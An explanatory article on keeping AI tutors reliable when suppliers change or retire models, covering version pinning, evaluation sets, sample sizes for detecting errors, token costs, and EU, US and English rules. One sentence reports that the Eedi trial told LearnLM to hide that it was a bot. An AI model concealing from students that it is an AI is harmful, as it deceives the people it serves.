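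Unannounced changes to a model are harder to notice than a withdrawn interface because the software keeps running. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version added formatting around the code. With the formatting removed, 70% of the June programs worked, so GPT-4 had become better at programming, but the added formatting broke software that expected plain code.

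OpenAI had announced the new version, but developers who requested the model simply as "gpt-4" moved to it automatically. Those results are old, and the particular faults are not evidence about today's models. But a deliberate upgrade can cause similar trouble. In a newer comparison, the homework grader that Hajizada and colleagues built was much less consistent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.1, and a developer who switched would have seen no error message.

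### Fixing the version and testing the next one

A developer can prevent most silent changes by requesting a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of a general name that may later point to a different version. This works only until the version's retirement date. OpenAI now lists that date in a form software can read, so a program can check it every day and alert the developer.

Teachers who build a tutor inside a chat product have less control than developers who use the API. Education customers lost GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT after 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Those developers can keep it for another nine months.

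The next step is to save an evaluation set of real student work, because invented answers tend to be too tidy. The set should include spelling mistakes, half-finished answers and cases that caused trouble before. Texas collects such material every spring, when people score a random tenth of the answers to the state test. The developer should keep the set on its own systems, along with the prompts and course files. OpenAI offered a service for running evaluations, called Evals, but scheduled it to close on 30 November 2026.

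The developer then runs the whole set again before changing the model, the prompt or the retrieved documents. OpenAI recommends sending typical requests to the old and new models and comparing their output, speed and cost. Software can compare essay scores in minutes because the human marks already exist, but somebody has to read a tutor's new replies.

Preparing to use a second supplier takes more work than opening an account. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one developer warned that moving to Google's Gemini means using new software tools, changing how the model calls other programs, and adjusting the prompts. Moodle reduces some of this work by separating the parts that contact suppliers from the parts that teachers and students see, as its *AI Plugins* explains. A university can then change suppliers without rewriting every classroom feature, though it still has to test the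 new model's answers.

Khan Academy already works with two suppliers. Khanmigo was built on OpenAI's models, and in August 2026 the organisation launched classroom tools based on Gemini (Carter, 2026, *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms*). Having a second supplier doesn't mean it could move Khanmigo to Gemini immediately, because a backup model is ready only if it has passed the same tests as the main one.

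An open-weight model offers stronger protection, because nobody can withdraw a copy the developer has already downloaded. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a campus tutor that runs on the institution's own hardware. It searches only the materials for the student's course and reports when they do not contain an answer. The institution has to maintain the computers and decide when to replace an ageing model. An open model hosted by someone else gives much less protection. Stanford's shared AI service removed one such model, GLM 5.3 Flash, on 5 November 2026, according to its *AI Playground & AI API Gateway Release Notes*.

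### Noticing a rise in errors from 2% to 4%

Suppose 2% of a tutor's replies contain a serious mistake, and a new model would raise this to 4%. A short test could easily miss the change. In 100 replies, the developer would expect two mistakes from the old model, but there is a 23% chance that the new model would make two or fewer and so look no worse.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of replies needed from each model is:

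*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)²

*n* = 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,137

This assumes that the two models answer different questions. Giving both models the same questions can considerably reduce the number needed. If the new model repeats all the old mistakes and adds as many new ones, about 400 questions are enough. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, using the same questions barely reduces the number. A developer who doesn't know in advance which case is closer should plan for the larger number.

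Reading 1,137 replies takes about 12 hours at 37.6 seconds each, the time it took to check a ChatGPT hint in the OATutor experiment. Reading whole conversations would take much longer. The developer can reuse the judgements of the old model's replies and read only the new ones. Detecting the same rise among English learners alone would require just as many replies to English learners.

Smaller teams can reasonably test for the most harmful mistakes more thoroughly than for the rest. A program can check thousands of arithmetic answers at almost no cost, so people can spend their time reading the replies where a wrong explanation would do the most harm.

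### A bill that grows with use

Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Each message costs more than its length suggests, because the developer usually sends the instructions, relevant course material and earlier conversation again every time. The yearly bill is:

cost = students × messages per student × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

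Take a tutor with 10,000 students who each send 20 messages a week for 36 weeks, or 7.2 million messages in total. Each request contains 3,000 tokens of input, and each reply has 150. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI will sell until January, launched at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At those prices:

- Input: 7.2 million × 3,000 × $2 / 1 million = $43,200
- Output: 7.2 million × 150 × $8 / 1 million = $8,640

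The total is $51,840 a year, or $5.18 per student. More than four fifths of it is for text the student never sees. Sending a prompt as long as the one in Pisan's programming tutor (160,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 tokens) with every message would add about $58 per student at full price. Suppliers give large discounts on text that stays the same from one request to the next. With GPT-4.1's 75% discount, the extra cost would be about $14 per student.

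A hand-built tutor, by contrast, costs the same to write whether 500 students use it or 50,000. If authors earn $50 an hour, a ten-hour course that takes 2,000 hours to write costs $100,000. The table shows how long the model charges would take to reach that amount.

| Students | Model charges per year | Time to reach $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2,592 | 39 years |
| 10,000 | $51,840 | 1.9 years |
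| 50,000 | $259,200 | under 5 months |

A language model is therefore cheap for a small course but can become expensive for a popular one. The comparison is rough, because a model can discuss far more than ten hours of material, and a hand-built course also needs hosting and updates. Model prices may fall, but each additional student will still add to the bill.

Testing costs, by contrast, do not depend on the number of students. Twelve hours of checking costs $600 at the same wage, so two model changes a year would add $1,200. That is a minor expense for the tutor with 10,000 students but almost half of the model bill for one with 500.

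Developers can avoid much of this dependence by generating hints once, having people check them, and saving the results. Saved hints cost almost nothing to show again and keep working after the supplier retires the model, though they are less flexible than live replies.

### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives different duties to the company that supplies a general model, the developer who builds a product on it, and the school that uses the product. A developer who sells a marking tool that runs on an OpenAI model is the legal "provider" of that tool, and can't pass responsibility for unfair marks to OpenAI just because OpenAI's model produced them.

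The strictest rules for school software apply to uses that the law classes as high-risk. For education, these depend on what the software does, not on which model it contains:

| Use | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Deciding admissions or assigning students to schools | High-risk |
| Marking work or otherwise evaluating learning | High-risk |
| Estimating what students know in order to steer their lessons | High-risk |
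| Deciding what level of education a student should receive | High-risk |
| Watching for cheating during tests | High-risk |
| Explaining a topic without assessing the student | Usually not high-risk |
| Drafting questions for a teacher to edit | Usually not high-risk |

Some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, but listed uses that build profiles of individual people are not. A chat tutor may therefore become high-risk when its developer adds a record of what each student knows to help it choose better problems.

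The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For the educational uses in the table, they now apply from 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Developers will then have to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. Schools will have to follow the instructions and put suitable people in charge of oversight.

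Many systems already on the market by that date will be exempt from the new duties for a while, unless their design changes significantly. Replacing a retired model might count as one. A developer relying on this exemption should get legal advice before the supplier's next retirement date.

Model suppliers' duties began earlier, in August 2025, and the amendment did not change the date when the EU AI Office's full enforcement role starts, 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. A supplier must tell developers what the model can and cannot do, which uses are permitted, how to connect it to other software, and what kinds of data it was trained on. The supplier must also publish a summary of the training material. Suppliers of some open-source models do not have to give developers this documentation, so a team that chooses one for independence may have to investigate more itself.

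None of this requires OpenAI or Google to test whether a model marks 14-year-olds' essays fairly in Portuguese. That remains the developer's job, and an evaluation set of real student work would supply much of the evidence. A school that uses a general chatbot to mark exams, when the supplier never intended that use, may also become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the developer's legal duties by accident.

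Two other EU rules already affect tutor design. Since February 2025, the law has banned software that infers students' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so a tutor cannot use a webcam to detect boredom. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. A developer could not simply reuse the Eedi trial's instruction to LearnLM to hide that it was a bot.

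### Children's data and British product standards

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's revised privacy rule for children under 13 limits what a developer can do with the conversations afterwards. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. They cannot keep children's data indefinitely and need a written policy for deleting it. They also need separate parental consent to share the data with another company, unless the sharing is essential to the service. Sending a child's question to a model supplier to get a reply may be essential, but the commission has said that training AI is not.

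A developer therefore needs a contract that bars the supplier from training on students' messages, and software that deletes those messages on schedule. Deletion makes an evaluation set harder to maintain, because the set's value depends on keeping the same student work for years. Even with names removed, an answer may identify a child by mentioning a school, a sibling or an illness, so someone should check each piece before it goes into the permanent set.

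England's Department for Education expanded its product safety standards for generative AI in January 2026. The standards are guidance for schools and suppliers, not a law like the EU's. The department expects products for students to offer help gradually instead of giving complete answers by default, and developers to test new versions before release. To follow the standards, a developer whose supplier retires a model in January would need to find time for another full round of tests during the school year.
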